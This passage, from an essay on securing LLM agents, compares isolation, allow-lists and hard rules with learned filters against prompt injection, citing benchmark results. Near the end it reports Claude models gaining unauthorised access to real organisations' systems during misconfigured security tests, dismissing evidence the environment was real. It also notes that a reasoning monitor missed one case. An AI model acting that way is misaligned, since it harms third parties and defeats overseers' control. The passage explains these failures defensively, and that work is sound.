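Isolation doesn't require anyone to understand the agent's requests. An environment without a network connection can't send out a secret, whatever the agent runs inside it. Singh and Srinivasa tested isolation on small coding tasks with a single model. It prevented all the harm they measured. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required uploading a report.

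They then let a program outside the environment make uploads to one approved service. The harmless uploads worked again, but attacks could now send a secret to that service because the rule checked only where the data was going, not what it contained. A very strict check of the content stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports whose formatting differed slightly. When the researchers made the check ignore such differences, it accepted the harmless reports and still stopped both attacks. They ran each test only a few times, so the results show that such a check can work but don't establish how often it will.

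A fixed workflow is the strictest of these limits. Suppose a shop's program gives each complaint to a language model, which may answer only "refund", "exchange" or "person". Ordinary code does the rest and treats any other answer as "person". If the workflow contains three such choices, it has at most 27 (3³) paths, and testers can try them all. An attacker who hides an instruction in a complaint may be able to choose the path, but can't get a refund larger than the order cost if the code caps refunds at that amount.

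Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction matters little to a shop that handles the same few complaints every day, but it would remove most of the reason for using a coding assistant.

### Refusing anything that isn't on the list

Operators can list forbidden actions and allow everything else, or list permitted actions and refuse everything else. The choice matters most when a new tool appears. An agent limited only by a list of forbidden actions can use the tool immediately, because nobody has thought to forbid it. If the operator lists permitted actions instead, the agent can't use the tool until somebody adds it.

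If an agent completes three hundred tasks successfully with six tools, that record puts no limit on how often it would fail with a seventh. A rule that permits only the original six blocks the seventh, regardless of what that tool does or how the agent behaves when it sees it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) refuses by default any call to a tool that the policy doesn't mention. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) does the same for servers that offer agents a changing set of tools. If the list of allowed tools for an email server contains only "search", ordinary code refuses a request to delete every message, even if the server has started to offer that function. The refusal happens before anything reaches the network.

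The list has to be specific. A rule that allowed all web requests would have let through the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

Refusal by default can make an agent much less useful. Li and colleagues tested a defence called Tool Filter, which chooses the tools for a task based on the user's request and withholds the rest. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o solved 53.3% of tasks without a defence but only 8.3% with Tool Filter, which had often removed a tool that looked irrelevant at the start but was needed later. Progent can add permissions during a task, but GPT-4o solved only 6.7% of the tasks with it, because it had trouble assigning the right permissions among more than 30 tools.

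In *ToolGuardian* (2026), an operator can admit a new tool with restrictions rather than only accept or reject it. For example, a tool that reads private data and also uses the network may be useful but too risky to admit without limits. No such examination can judge every possible tool correctly, so the restrictions have to stay in force while the tool runs. An operator can also send refused requests to a person, but this causes more interruptions.

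### A rule compared with a 99% filter

Many products instead use a filter, usually another learned model, that tries to recognise malicious text. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks and an attacker makes 300 independent attempts. The probability that the filter stops them all is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so at least one gets through with a probability of about 95%. This is the rule of three from the attacker's side. A customer-service agent that reads email may receive 300 attempts in an afternoon.

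Attempts against a real filter aren't independent, which can make matters worse. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating a failed attack won't help, but an attacker who finds one text that works can reuse it every time. The 99% is also an average over attacks the testers chose, while attackers choose their own. Willison compares such filters with defences against older kinds of attack on websites, where nobody would accept a 1% failure rate.

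The filters that Li and colleagues tested with GPT-4o either fell far short of 99% effectiveness or blocked nearly everything. PromptGuard2 lowered the share of successful attacks from 37.8% to 27.2%. ProtectAI's filter lowered it to 0.9%, but the agent then completed none of its tasks even when there was no attack. The filter couldn't distinguish attacks from helpful instructions such as "Please log in first".

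Newer models often resist the standard attacks without any filter. *Trident* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 undefended on AgentDojo, and it resisted all 909 attacks. If we treated those attacks as independent samples, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.3%. But on ReplanInject, where the hidden instructions fit in with the task, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against the same undefended model.

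Unlike a filter, a hard rule doesn't try to recognise attacks. If ordinary code sends email only to addresses on a list, and the code and the list are correct, the 300th attempt to reach another address fails just like the first. But the rule covers only the actions it describes. It won't stop an agent from giving its user a misleading summary of an email, which a filter might sometimes catch. Using both makes sense, as long as nobody relies on the filter where a single failure would be disastrous.

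### Wrong policies and harmful permitted actions

A hard rule enforces what people wrote, including their mistakes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 62.5% of AgentDojo tasks under one policy and 33.2% under another, with the same enforcement software. Policies can also be too loose. The only AgentDojo attack that succeeded against Trident even with an attentive user asked the agent to visit a web page, which the researchers' policy allowed without approval.

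Willison, who has worked on web security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about such policies. Sensible defaults would help, as would having specialists write the rules for a whole organisation. Neither guarantees that the rules are right, but people can read and debate a short policy, which they can't do with a model's billions of numbers.

Even a correct rule may permit a harmful action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, and an attacker has replaced the file. The agent's plan is correct because the user asked for the payment, but the information in the file is false. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs, and both failures were of this kind. According to their paper, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original tests was the same case, which CaMeL's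 developers had placed outside the scope of their defence.

Labels can't show whether a bill is genuine. Rules can limit the loss, for example by allowing payments only to suppliers already on file and only up to a fixed amount. The code also has to track the total paid, because ten payments, each below the limit, may add up to far more than the user intended. Somebody still has to check the bills that fall within those limits.

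### Faults in the enforcing code

The program that enforces a rule can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to track a label, so secret information can leave as if it were public. They wrote an alternative with a machine-checked proof that it handles labels correctly. It solved about twice as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. The proof assumes that developers have labelled each source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. The guarantee is also weaker when a plan explicitly declares untrusted data trustworthy, as the agent did in its two failures.

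Proofs of this kind don't cover how people set up the surrounding machines. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside company had built all the tests. The instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet.

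One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Another eventually realised that it was on the real internet and stopped. That model usually carried on when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the run, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three cases, which the company then saw as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real and by pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic believes both that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents and that a model should behave well when isolation fails.

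Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems, which are themselves learned models, would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught them. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A working network block would have given the same result whatever the model wrote.

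Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier had failed.

Writing "you have no internet access" in a prompt doesn't disconnect a machine. Testers can check the connection by running a small script inside the environment before each test. The script tries to reach an outside address, and the test goes ahead only if that attempt fails. This takes seconds and doesn't require predicting what the model will do, but it covers only the routes the script tries, and testers need to repeat it whenever somebody changes the configuration.
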